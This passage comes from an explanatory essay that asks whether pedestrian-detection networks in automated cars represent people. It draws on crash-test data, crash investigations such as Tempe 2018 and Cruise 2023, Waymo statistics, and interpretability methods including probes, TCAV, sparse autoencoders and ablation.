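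False alarms on clearly visible objects can be more informative than misses. A detector may miss a child because the image contains too little evidence, but a "pedestrian" box around a deer's legs shows what was enough to produce that label. This still doesn't prove that the detector lacks a concept of a human, because a detector trained without animals has no better label for a deer.

Retraining is the best way to distinguish a gap in the data from a missing concept. Engineers could add a few hundred photographs of wheelchair users to the training set and test the detector on other people who rarely appear in its training data, such as someone on crutches, a man with a child on his shoulders or a woman crawling out of a ditch. If the detector improves only on wheelchair users, it has probably learned one more kind of outline. If it improves on all of them, that would suggest it already represented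 something these people have in common and needed only a few examples to apply it more widely.

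## Track tests and crash investigations

On a closed track, researchers can drive a real car towards a mannequin and change only the mannequin's clothes between runs. Crash investigators cannot vary the conditions, but they can use an automated car's logs, which record what its sensors detected and how its software labelled it. Both kinds of evidence concern the whole car, and recognising a pedestrian is one of several steps in avoiding a collision.

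### A mannequin in reflective clothing

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, tested the automatic emergency braking of three 2023 cars at night. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2024) reports the tests, in which a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester each approached a crossing adult-sized mannequin at 40 km/h. The mannequin wore black, white, black with a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips on its limbs and joints. Illumination at the crossing, set with light towers, was 0, 10 or 20 lux. US federal guidance recommends 20 lux. The cars used low beams for all twelve combinations of clothing and lighting, and high beams in one extra test with the black outfit and no other lighting.

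The Honda hit the mannequin in 84 per cent of its trials, the Mazda in 88 per cent and the Subaru in 2 per cent (one trial). The table gives the average percentage by which the Honda and the Mazda cut their speed with their low beams on, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). A figure of 100 would mean the car always stopped in time.

| Outfit | Honda, 0 lux | Honda, 10 lux | Honda, 20 lux | Mazda, 0 lux | Mazda, 10 lux | Mazda, 20 lux |
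|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 9 | 39 | 30 | 31 | 84 |
| White | 0 | 95 | 62 | 38 | 33 | 32 |
| Reflective jacket | 0 | 0 | 0 | 53 | 58 | 62 |
| Reflective strips | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Subaru scored 100 in every condition except the strips at 10 lux, where it scored 82. For the black outfit on an unlit road, high beams raised the Honda's score from 0 to 40 and the Mazda's from 30 to 68.

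At 20 lux, the Mazda cut its speed by 84 per cent for the mannequin in the black outfit, so its sensors could evidently detect the mannequin in that light. It did not slow at all when the researchers added strips to the same outfit, so darkness cannot explain the result in the bottom row. The strips help human drivers, who quickly recognise a person from the way bright marks on the joints move.

IIHS does not know why the two systems failed. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the hardware may be inadequate or the detection software "too brittle" to cope with changes in how people look at night. The strips might break up the dark outline of the body, which would harm a detector that relies on the body's edges. They might also dazzle the camera, or resemble the road signs and posts that the software has to ignore. Repeating the test with matt white strips would help separate these explanations, because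 matt strips would break up the outline in the same way without the glare.

The Honda had earned IIHS's second-highest rating, "advanced", in an earlier night test in which the mannequin wore a black shirt and blue trousers. As with the benchmarks in the previous section, a good result on one kind of pedestrian did not carry over to others. But the Subaru, a 2023 production car, coped with all four outfits.

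A car succeeds in this test by braking for a mannequin. The test can therefore show that a system recognises a human shape across changes of clothing, but not that it has a concept of a human. Checking whether the car identifies the mannequin correctly and drives on would not help, because a careful human driver would brake for a mannequin too.

Emergency braking prevents crashes on public roads. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) describes a study of nearly 1,500 crashes involving cars from the 2017 to 2020 model years. Cars with emergency braking hit pedestrians 27 per cent less often than cars without it. The reduction was 32 per cent in daylight and 33 per cent in the dark under artificial lighting, but there was no difference on unlit roads at night. About three quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen at night.

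The systems also made no difference when the car was turning. A pedestrian looks much the same from a turning car as from one going straight, so this result probably has more to do with the sensors' field of view, or with predicting where the car and pedestrian will meet, than with recognising people.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system, which was in control at the time. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

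The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data. Its final report is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and its *Vehicle Automation Report* gives the complete timeline.

Uber's software labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". The label usually determined the goal that the software assigned to the object, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle in a traffic lane. The software combined this goal with the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history, to predict a path. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the history and started again from the current position. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary.

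The first label in the table came from radar and the rest from lidar, which measures distances by timing the reflections of laser pulses.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switching between vehicle and other | switching between stationary and along the left lane |
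| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian, but she might have died even if it had. The NTSB found that the design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software did not assign these pedestrians a goal, such as crossing the road, although it could predict their path from their speed and direction if it kept classifying them as pedestrians for long enough.

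At 1.5 seconds before impact, the car planned to steer to the right of the object. By 1.2 seconds there was no longer room, and the software registered an emergency. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. With 0.2 seconds left, the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard when a crash was already unavoidable. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

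The car had been able to stop much earlier. From its recorded speeds, it was about 50 metres from the woman at 2.6 seconds, travelling at about 20 metres per second. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³, so braking took 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to reach full strength. The car would have covered about 26 metres in that time and slowed to about 15 metres per second. It would then have needed another

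15² / (2 × 7) ≈ 16 metres

to stop, making 42 metres in all. By 1.2 seconds before impact, it had only about 22 metres left.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The agency said that Uber's poor safety culture, the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing also contributed. Uber had also set the car to switch off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the experimental system was driving.

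After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, and removed the one-second delay. It then ran a later version on the recorded sensor data. Uber told investigators that this version labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking with more than 4 seconds left. This was the company's own simulation of a crash it already knew about, and the new version also included other changes.

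### San Francisco, October 2023

A driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence of events from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by a law firm and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The times below are counted from the moment the taxi hit her.

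The taxi and a Nissan with a human driver had been waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, the woman began crossing on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. The taxi had been tracking her for half a minute and predicted she would clear its lane in time. It sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph during the 2.6 seconds she was in its lane. The prediction was correct, but Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for someone in a crosswalk.

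She then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The paths that the taxi's software predicted for her and the Nissan 4.8 seconds before the taxi hit her were consistent with a collision between them, but the software did not account for that possibility. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did, in view of one of the taxi's cameras. The software stopped tracking her at 2.0 seconds and then detected her as a pedestrian only intermittently, last at 0.3 seconds.

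The impact threw her into the taxi's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before the taxi hit her. According to Exponent's analysis, braking at that moment would have avoided contact, but the taxi sped up slightly. It sent a braking command 0.25 seconds before contact because it had detected something in the road ahead. The software sensibly treated this unidentified obstacle as a possible vulnerable road user, but the command came too late. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph and its left front wheel ran over her.

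The taxi stopped 1.8 seconds after impact and moved off a twentieth of a second later. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was designed to pull over. The misclassification was partly due to the car's body largely blocking the lidar's view of the pedestrian. A map error also contributed, because the software did not identify that the taxi was already in the outermost lane. The taxi dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped when the software detected that a wheel was slipping, but the software did not detect that a trapped person was the cause. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not label or track them.

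People disagree about how much of this was avoidable. Cruise wrote that its taxi "unavoidably struck her". According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent concluded that the taxi could not have predicted the accident. Koopman replies that a person caught in traffic beside the taxi was already a warning sign, and that Exponent acknowledged some drivers would have braked or swerved. His argument is persuasive for the last 0.78 seconds, when the taxi no longer needed foresight to avoid her.

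In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless systems. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and said the updated software would have kept the taxi where it was.

### Recognition, tracking, prediction and design

In both crashes, the car gave a person the wrong label, failed to connect her with earlier sightings, predicted her movements badly, and followed a badly chosen rule about what to do next. Any one of these failures can cause a car to hit someone.

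| Stage | Tempe | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | never labelled the woman a pedestrian | labelled her correctly until the Nissan hit her, then only intermittently |
| Tracking | discarded her history at each change of label | lost track of her 2 seconds before impact |
| Prediction | expected her to stay still or move along the next lane | did not consider that the Nissan might hit her |
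| Design | delayed braking for a second and did not brake hard to soften a crash | pulled over without waiting for remote staff to assess the situation |

Keeping the object's earlier positions could have helped in Tempe, as could better recognition. Those positions would have shown something crossing the road towards the car's lane, whatever its label. Instead, each change of label separated the woman from her earlier positions, so the software did not treat her as one lasting body. However, a rule that engineers had written and later changed caused this failure, so it is weak evidence about what a neural network can learn about lasting objects, which researchers can test directly.

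In San Francisco, the software recognised and tracked the woman well while she was walking. Once a car had knocked her down a few feet away, the software could not clearly sense where she was and needed to infer that she must still be nearby and might be under the taxi. Exponent accepted that an alert human driver would have known there had been an impact and would have investigated before driving on. Of everything in the two investigations, this comes closest to supporting Shane's claim that such a system doesn't know what a human is.

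But Cruise was able to fix the taxi's response by changing how it classified collisions, without giving it any knowledge of people. A taxi could stay put after hitting something without any idea that a person might be trapped. So neither its earlier behaviour nor its corrected behaviour shows whether it has a concept of a human.

Neither crash shows how an image classifier performs by itself, because both cars combined cameras with lidar and radar. In Tempe, all the labels in the timeline came from radar or lidar, which measure distance and movement rather than taking photographs, so Shane's "lines and textures" hardly describe what went wrong. The San Francisco crash is more relevant because the legs were in the side camera's view, but the failure to label them might have come from the image network or from the software that decided which detections to keep.

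### Driverless cars in 2025 and 2026

The most extensive later evidence comes from Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. By March 2026 its taxis had driven 220.6 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo counts 6 crashes with an injured pedestrian over that distance, and estimates that human drivers would have had 81 in the same areas. The reduction is

(81 − 6) / 81 ≈ 93 per cent.

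In an earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, Waymo had put it at 92 per cent.

These are the company's own figures, but it has to report injury crashes to the federal regulator, and its methods have been peer reviewed. Six crashes is a small count, but if only chance variation is considered, it is compatible with a true average of up to about 13, which would still be a reduction of 84 per cent.

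The figure for human drivers is harder to check. It includes a correction for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without it, the figure would be about 55 and the reduction would be 89 per cent. The estimate does not adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. Quartz (2026) adds that the taxis drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

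Even with generous allowance for these problems, the taxis hit far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, so they must be good at detecting people in ordinary traffic. However, the human drivers include some who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A car that monitors every direction and avoids anything solid could do much better than those drivers without distinguishing a person from a wheelie bin.

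The totals also do not show how a Waymo would respond to someone whom another car had knocked into its path, because this happens too rarely to affect a count of all pedestrian crashes much. There is more evidence about people who cross away from a crosswalk, as the woman in Tempe did.

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to the preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of the last car in a queue and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The taxi was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet beyond a stretch with a 15 mph limit. It braked but hit her near its right headlight. She had minor injuries and walked to the kerb.

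Waymo says the taxi detected her as soon as she emerged (KFI AM 640, *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near School, NHTSA Launches Investigation*, 2026). The company also says the taxi slowed to 6 mph before contact, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (Thubron, *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school*). At those speeds, the human driver's car would have hit her with (14/6)² ≈ 5.4 times as much energy, because impact energy rises with the square of the speed. The Robot Report noted at the time that Waymo's comparison was hard to verify because the company had not released a video.

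If Waymo's account is right, the taxi did not fail to recognise the child, but it may still have needed to go more slowly before any child was visible. According to BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child*, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, is examining whether the taxi was cautious enough so close to a school. Many drivers would expect children to step out from behind a line of parents' cars at that time of the morning. A driving system could slow down simply because it had a rule about school zones, so slowing down would not by itself show that it had inferred that children might be hidden there.

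Stopped school buses raise a similar problem. American drivers must generally stop for a bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be about to cross. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo taxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for one. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the taxi then prompted a remote assistant to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the taxi drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

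Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025 to stop its taxis from passing school buses. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reports that the regulator has opened a new investigation into whether the recall worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* puts the number of vehicles at 2,895 and reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix.

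## Looking inside a network for a representation of a person

A car's record on the road doesn't show what its network represents, because very different internal arrangements can produce the same braking. In the opinion paper *Deep Nets*, Yuille and Liu (2018) suggested that the weights of networks at that time were like a "dictionary of templates" for image patterns. Such a network can handle patterns that fall between its training examples but not patterns far outside them, and they note that driving datasets almost never contain a baby sitting in the road.

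A detector built this way might have one template for a woman walking and another for a woman sitting, with only the final label in common. Or it might compute some quantity that is high for people of every kind and base its score on that. To find out which, researchers have to examine the network's activity, which is the numbers it computes between the image and the score. In a convolutional network, each filter is a unit, and its activity is one number for every position in the image.

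### Matching units to parts of a picture

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) developed a way to label units automatically. They used a large collection of images in which annotators had marked most objects, body parts and materials pixel by pixel. Texture labels applied to whole images, and a program had assigned the colour labels. For each unit, the method finds the activity level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions across the collection, and highlights those positions. It then compares the highlighted area with the area that annotators marked as, for example, "head", using the same measure of overlap as the box loss. If a unit highlights 1,000 pixels, the heads cover 600, and 200 pixels are in both areas, the overlap is 200/(1,000 + 600 − 200), or about 0.14. The unit gets the label with the highest overlap, if that overlap exceeds 0.04.

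Units in the early layers mostly matched colours and textures, while units in later layers more often matched objects and their parts. Some units matched human heads in networks trained without labels, including one that solved jigsaw puzzles made from photographs and one that restored colour to black-and-white pictures. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found several head units in a VGG-16 network trained only to name types of scene, such as "ski resort". The network had no labels for heads or aeroplanes, but one unit could separate aeroplanes from other objects in ImageNet with 85.6 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

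A match shows that a unit's activity tends to be high where the named thing is, but not that the name is the best description. The program labelled one unit "crosswalk", while a person who looked at the same highlighted areas wrote "horizontal lines". A unit labelled "head" could similarly respond to any round shape above a pair of sloping edges.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises how small the overlaps are. Even the best examples reached only 0.30, and in the network with the most labelled units, only a small fraction of units exceeded 0.04. That threshold is low, since two areas of equal size pass it if they share about 8 per cent of their pixels. However, the method also limits the scores. If people filled 5 per cent of all the pixels, a unit that highlighted 0.5 per cent could score at most 0.10, even if every highlighted pixel were on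 a person.

Failing to find a unit that matches "person" is only weak evidence that a network doesn't represent people. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the activity of the 256 units in one layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. A later step can undo the rotation exactly, so the network's answers need not change. Yet the number of different concepts that matched a unit fell by 80 per cent. A detector could therefore have a good representation of people that is spread over hundreds of units, none of which would be labelled "person".

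### Probes

A probe can find information that is spread out in this way. Researchers run the network on labelled images, record its activity at one layer, and train a small classifier to predict the labels from the activity alone. The network itself stays unchanged. A linear probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ),

where h is the list of activity values, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant and p is the probability that the property is present. For h = (2, 0.5, 1), w = (1.5, −1, 0.5) and b = −1, the sum is 3 − 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 2, and p is 0.88. Researchers keep the probe this simple so that the network, rather than the probe, has to do most of the work.

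Schwalbe (2021), in *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, trained what are in effect linear probes to locate legs, arms, feet, hands and eyes from the activity of several networks. One was Mask R-CNN, a detector that also outlines each object it finds. It was trained on COCO, whose classes include people but no body parts, yet the probes located body parts from its activity, and did so better than probes on two smaller classifiers.

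Schwalbe also compared the probes' weights by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The weights for legs were similar to those for feet, and the weights for arms were similar to those for hands. The weights for eyes differed most from the rest. Probes trained only on people of one apparent size had weights close to those of probes trained on all sizes, with cosines above 0.7 in the best layers. The match was weakest for the most distant people.

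The network represents a distant leg in much the same way as a near one, which is evidence against a separate template for each size. Mask R-CNN dates from 2017, so some detectors around the time Shane gave her talk already contained information about body parts as well as lines and textures.

The networks may not have used that information. Suppose a detector's score for "pedestrian" is 3h₁, and h₂ happens to be high whenever legs are visible. A probe could detect legs perfectly from h₂, but changing h₂ would not affect the score. Schwalbe read the activity without altering it, so the results don't show that Mask R-CNN finds people by their legs.

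Like any trained classifier, a probe can also rely on things that often appear with its target. A probe for seated people, for example, might learn to recognise benches. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, a study of networks that plan a car's path, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) guard against a related problem by testing their probes on entire drives left out of the probes' training, because neighbouring frames from the same drive are nearly identical. They also deduct points if a classifier can identify the scenario from the network's activity.

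A probe for "person" in a pedestrian detector would be a weak test, since training rewards the detector for producing that information. A more informative probe would test for a distinction missing from the labels, such as whether a figure is alive or printed on a poster. The probe would have to learn this distinction from some posters and then succeed on statues or reflections.

### Concept activation vectors

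In 2018 Been Kim and colleagues published Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a method for checking whether a network's answer depends on a concept found by a probe. In their best-known example, they asked whether a classifier's score for "zebra" depends on stripes.

To ask whether a pedestrian classifier depends on visible legs, researchers would collect pictures with legs and pictures without, and train a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activity at one layer. The concept activation vector v is the direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the pictures with legs. They would then run the network on a set of pedestrians and calculate, for each picture x, the directional derivative

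S(x) = ∇s(h)·v,

where h is the activity for that picture, s(h) is the score that the rest of the network computes from it, and ∇s(h) lists how fast the score changes with each value in h. If ∇s(h) = (0.5, −0.2) and v = (0.6, 0.8), then S(x) = 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14. The number is positive, so a small step towards "legs" would raise the pedestrian score.

The TCAV score is the share of pictures for which S(x) is positive. If S(x) is 0.14, 0.30, −0.05, 0.02 and 0.11 for five pictures of pedestrians, four of the five values are positive, so the score is 0.8. Researchers repeat the calculation with vectors made from random sets of pictures to check that 0.8 is higher than chance would produce.

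A high score shows that the network's answer is sensitive to the direction in question, which an ordinary probe cannot show. But the score counts a sensitivity of 0.02 the same as one of 0.30, and it describes only very small changes. Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018), in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, point out that gradient-based methods hold only over a limited range. When a network is already almost certain that it has found a pedestrian, the gradient may be close to zero, even though removing the legs might change the answer.

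The vector's name can also mislead. Photographs of wheelchair users may contain more ramps and hospital corridors than other photographs do, and the vector would then point partly towards ramps. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, object that TCAV finds correlations and cannot confirm that a concept drives the decision. That is slightly harsh, since the derivative does measure the network's own sensitivity, but the network may be sensitive to something other than the concept the researchers had in mind.

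### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and concept vectors only find what researchers choose to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead splits a network's activity into components, which researchers then label. The method is based on the idea that a network can store more features than it has units by letting them overlap, so a single unit often responds to several unrelated things.

The autoencoder is a second, much smaller network that trains on the first one's activity. It turns a list of activity values x into a longer list f of components, and then tries to rebuild x from f:

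f = max(0, W(x − c) + b) and x̂ = Df + c.

Here W and D are tables of learned weights, b and c are learned constants, and the maximum replaces every negative number with zero. Training reduces

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ).

The first part is the error in rebuilding x. The second penalises active components, so nearly all components are zero for any given image patch. The constant λ sets the balance between the two.

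Stevens and colleagues trained autoencoders with 24,576 components on the activity of CLIP, a vision-language model, and of DINOv2, which learned from images alone. They named the components by looking at the image patches where each was most active. One component in CLIP was active for photographs of car accidents, crashed planes and cartoons of crashes. The closest component they could find in DINOv2 did not respond reliably to all of these. Another CLIP component was active for the Rio de Janeiro skyline, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not for Machu Picchu or the flag of Argentina. The closest match in DINOv2 responded most strongly to lamps.

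They conclude that captions teach CLIP to group pictures that mean the same thing but look different. *Language modulates vision* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides some support. It compared three networks with the same basic design, measuring how similar each network's activity was for different pairs of objects and checking the results against people's judgements of similarity. CLIP's results matched people's judgements best, followed by those of a ResNet-50 trained on single-word labels, and then those of MoCo, trained on images without labels. However, CLIP had also trained on a far larger set of images, so language was not the only difference between the networks.

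The crash component is less abstract than it first appears. Stevens and colleagues report that it was also active for damaged metal in general, and cartoons of crashes show crumpled bonnets too. The component may respond to wreckage rather than to accidents. Testing it on images of near misses, which leave no wreckage, would help to distinguish the two.

The finding about DINOv2 is weaker than the one about CLIP. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) warns that a sparse autoencoder is not guaranteed to contain the concept under investigation. DINOv2 might have a representation of crashes that this autoencoder split up or missed. DINOv2 did well on the visual anagrams, so it can do more than match patches of texture.

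The result also depends on how many components the autoencoder has. With a few hundred, it may have one for people in general, but with 24,576 it has room for separate components for cyclists, crowds and men in profile. Motzkus and Bernhard describe nested "Matryoshka" autoencoders, named after the Russian dolls, in which a small first group of components has to rebuild the network's activity by itself and larger groups add detail. The first group tends to capture general features and the later ones more specific ones. Anyone who finds five components for five kinds of pedestrian should therefore check a smaller autoencoder before concluding that the network has no general representation of people.

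### One unit for a photograph, a drawing and a name

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh and colleagues found individual units in a version of CLIP that responded to photographs of a particular person, drawings of the same person and the person's written name. Quiroga and colleagues had found cells in the human brain that behave in a similar way in 2005.

A face and the letters of a name share no pattern of lines or textures, so Shane's description of the materials does not fit these units. The units also respond to a wider range of inputs than Buckner's account of abstraction covers, in which the network only has to handle different views of the same kind of thing.

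However, CLIP could learn to link the three without any idea of who the person is, because it is trained to match pictures with their captions. A caption with a superhero's name may accompany a film still, a comic page or a poster with the name printed on it, and a unit that responds to all of them helps match each picture with its caption. The Spider-Man unit also responded to photographs of spiders and to the written word "spider". Spiders are associated with Spider-Man, but nobody who has the concept of Spider-Man thinks a spider is an example of him.

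The model's mistakes suggest the same thing. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) illustrates an effect discovered by Goh and colleagues: writing "tiger" on a photograph can lead CLIP to label it as a tiger. A person who reads the word will also think of tigers, but will not believe that there is one in the picture. The link between word and animal is much the same for people and CLIP, but people also keep track of whether they are looking at the animal or its name. CLIP's label evidently did not depend enough on that difference.

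Of the five abilities, such a unit is excellent evidence of recognition across changes of appearance, but not of telling a person from a depiction, because it responds to both. Some other part of the network might record the difference, as some part of the human brain must, since the brain also has cells that respond to pictures. A unit for one celebrity is also weak evidence that the network represents humans in general. The unit alone seems to be a learned association, and whether it is part of a concept depends on how the rest of the network uses it.

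### Changing the activity

All these methods produce a guess about what a part of a network does. Researchers can test the guess by changing that part and running the network again. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) explains that if a component causes some behaviour, altering it should change the behaviour predictably.

The simplest change is to set a unit to zero. In 2020 Bau and colleagues found that the four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. With all 512 units of the layer, the network told ski resorts from other scenes with 81.4 per cent accuracy. Without those four, its accuracy fell to 64.0 per cent, and without the 20 most important it fell to 53.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Accuracy over all 365 kinds of scene fell only from 53.3 to 52.6 per cent. This partly answers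 the criticism of unit labelling that nobody knew whether the labelled units affected the network's classifications.

Overall accuracy can also hide a serious loss. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) explains that a classifier with 365 categories can do very badly on one of them with almost no effect on its overall accuracy. Complete failure on one category lowers overall accuracy by at most 1/365, or about 0.27 percentage points. If a detector stopped recognising wheelchair users, its score on most benchmarks would change just as little.

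Activation patching copies activity from one run of a network into another. For pedestrians, researchers would save a component's activity for the photograph of the woman at the kerb, then insert it while the network processes the same kerb without her. If the "pedestrian" score rises sharply, that component is enough to produce much of the answer. The anagram researchers intervened differently, by restricting which patches of an image could exchange information.

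With a sparse autoencoder, researchers can alter one component and leave the rest of the activity alone. Stevens and colleagues do this by changing the component, rebuilding the activity, and adding back whatever the autoencoder had failed to rebuild in the first place. The steps reduce to

x′ = x + (fᵢ′ − fᵢ)dᵢ,

where fᵢ is the old value of component i, fᵢ′ is the new one and dᵢ is that component's column in D. Setting a component from 3 to 0 therefore subtracts 3dᵢ from the activity.

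Reducing a component the researchers had named "blue feathers" made a classifier that used CLIP's activity change its answer for a blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Suppressing a "sand" component in DINOv2 made the program that labelled each region of the picture change "sand" to "earth" and "water", and left the other regions mostly unchanged. These are selected examples and don't show how often such changes work. Blue and sand are also closer to Shane's "lines and textures and things" than a person is.

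Strengthening a component can be as informative as removing it. Bau and colleagues did this in a network that generates pictures of churches. Turning up 20 "door" units on part of a building produced a door, especially where there was already a window, but doing the same in a tree or the sky almost never did. Turning off 20 "tree" units removed over half of the tree pixels, and the network filled in the walls and windows behind them. They suggest that the network had computed more of the scene than it displayed. But it may have generated the missing walls only once the trees had gone, and either way a generator has to produce whole scenes, whereas a detector does not.

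Interventions can also mislead. Harradon and colleagues warn that changing a network's activity directly can create patterns that no real image would produce, and the network's response to these may have little to do with how it normally works. Altering one component can also activate another that usually accompanies it, and the result may depend on the layer and the size of the change. If removing a component has no effect, another may be performing the same function.

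### An experiment on pedestrians

To find out whether a detector has a shared representation of people, researchers could look for a component that is active for standing people, and then check whether it also matters for people who are seated, partly hidden or drawn. They would remove the component and compare the detector's scores before and after, both for all these people and for the other kinds of object it recognises. The table gives invented results for two detectors. One uses a single component for all people. The other has separate templates, and the researchers have removed the one for standing people.

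| What is in the picture | Score before removal | After removal, shared component | After removal, separate templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman standing at the kerb | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Woman in a wheelchair | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Child partly hidden by a van | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Drawing of a runner | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| Dog (score for "dog") | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Car (score for "car") | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

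The dog and car rows serve as controls, because damage to any important part of a network can lower every score. If the dog's score also fell sharply, the component might represent animals, or anything with legs. Researchers should also remove randomly chosen components of similar strength for comparison, and match the figures for size, since a component that responds to large upright shapes could otherwise be mistaken for one that represents people. Patching the component into an empty street would test whether adding it raises the person score.

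A result like the one in the third column would be much better evidence of a general representation than a low miss rate, which a large enough collection of templates could also achieve. It would support the first of the five abilities, but not the ability to tell people from depictions, because the same component is also used for the drawing. To support that ability, researchers would need to find another component that differs between the real runner and the drawn one, and show that altering it makes the detector accept posters or reject people. Results like those in the last column would be consistent with the dictionary of templates, unless using a smaller autoencoder or removing several components together revealed something shared.

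Researchers have carried out parts of this experiment. Harradon and colleagues came closest in 2018, with a VGG-16 classifier trained on the INRIA pedestrian images. They used autoencoders to reduce the network's activity to a small number of components, then altered these and measured the change in the probability of each class. They wanted to know which components most affected the decision, not whether the same component serves for every kind of person. Their network also classified images without locating the people in them.

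Schwalbe studied human body parts in an actual detector, but did not alter the network's activity. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) reports removing parts from detectors descended from DETR. In 2026 Motzkus and Bernhard suppressed individual autoencoder components in driving networks, which improved the networks' scores for avoiding collisions and obeying traffic lights without retraining. Those networks rate possible paths for the car, so a component could affect the ratings by representing obstacles in general rather than people specifically.

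None of these studies tracks how one component responds to standing, seated, hidden and drawn people in a working detector. A carmaker may have done this privately. RF-DETR would be a convenient detector to start with because it is built on DINOv2, whose activity researchers have already broken into components. Anyone doing this would need to train a new autoencoder on the finished detector's activity, since training on labelled boxes may have changed what the old components respond to.

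## Tests of whether a system tracks lasting objects

A detector could use the same internal component for every kind of person and still fail to link a woman who walks behind a van to the same woman when she comes out on the other side. Showing that a system treats a person as one lasting body, one of the five abilities, therefore requires evidence from video. Psychologists have tested infants for something close to this ability since the 1980s, and AI researchers have adapted their method.

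### What infants expect of objects

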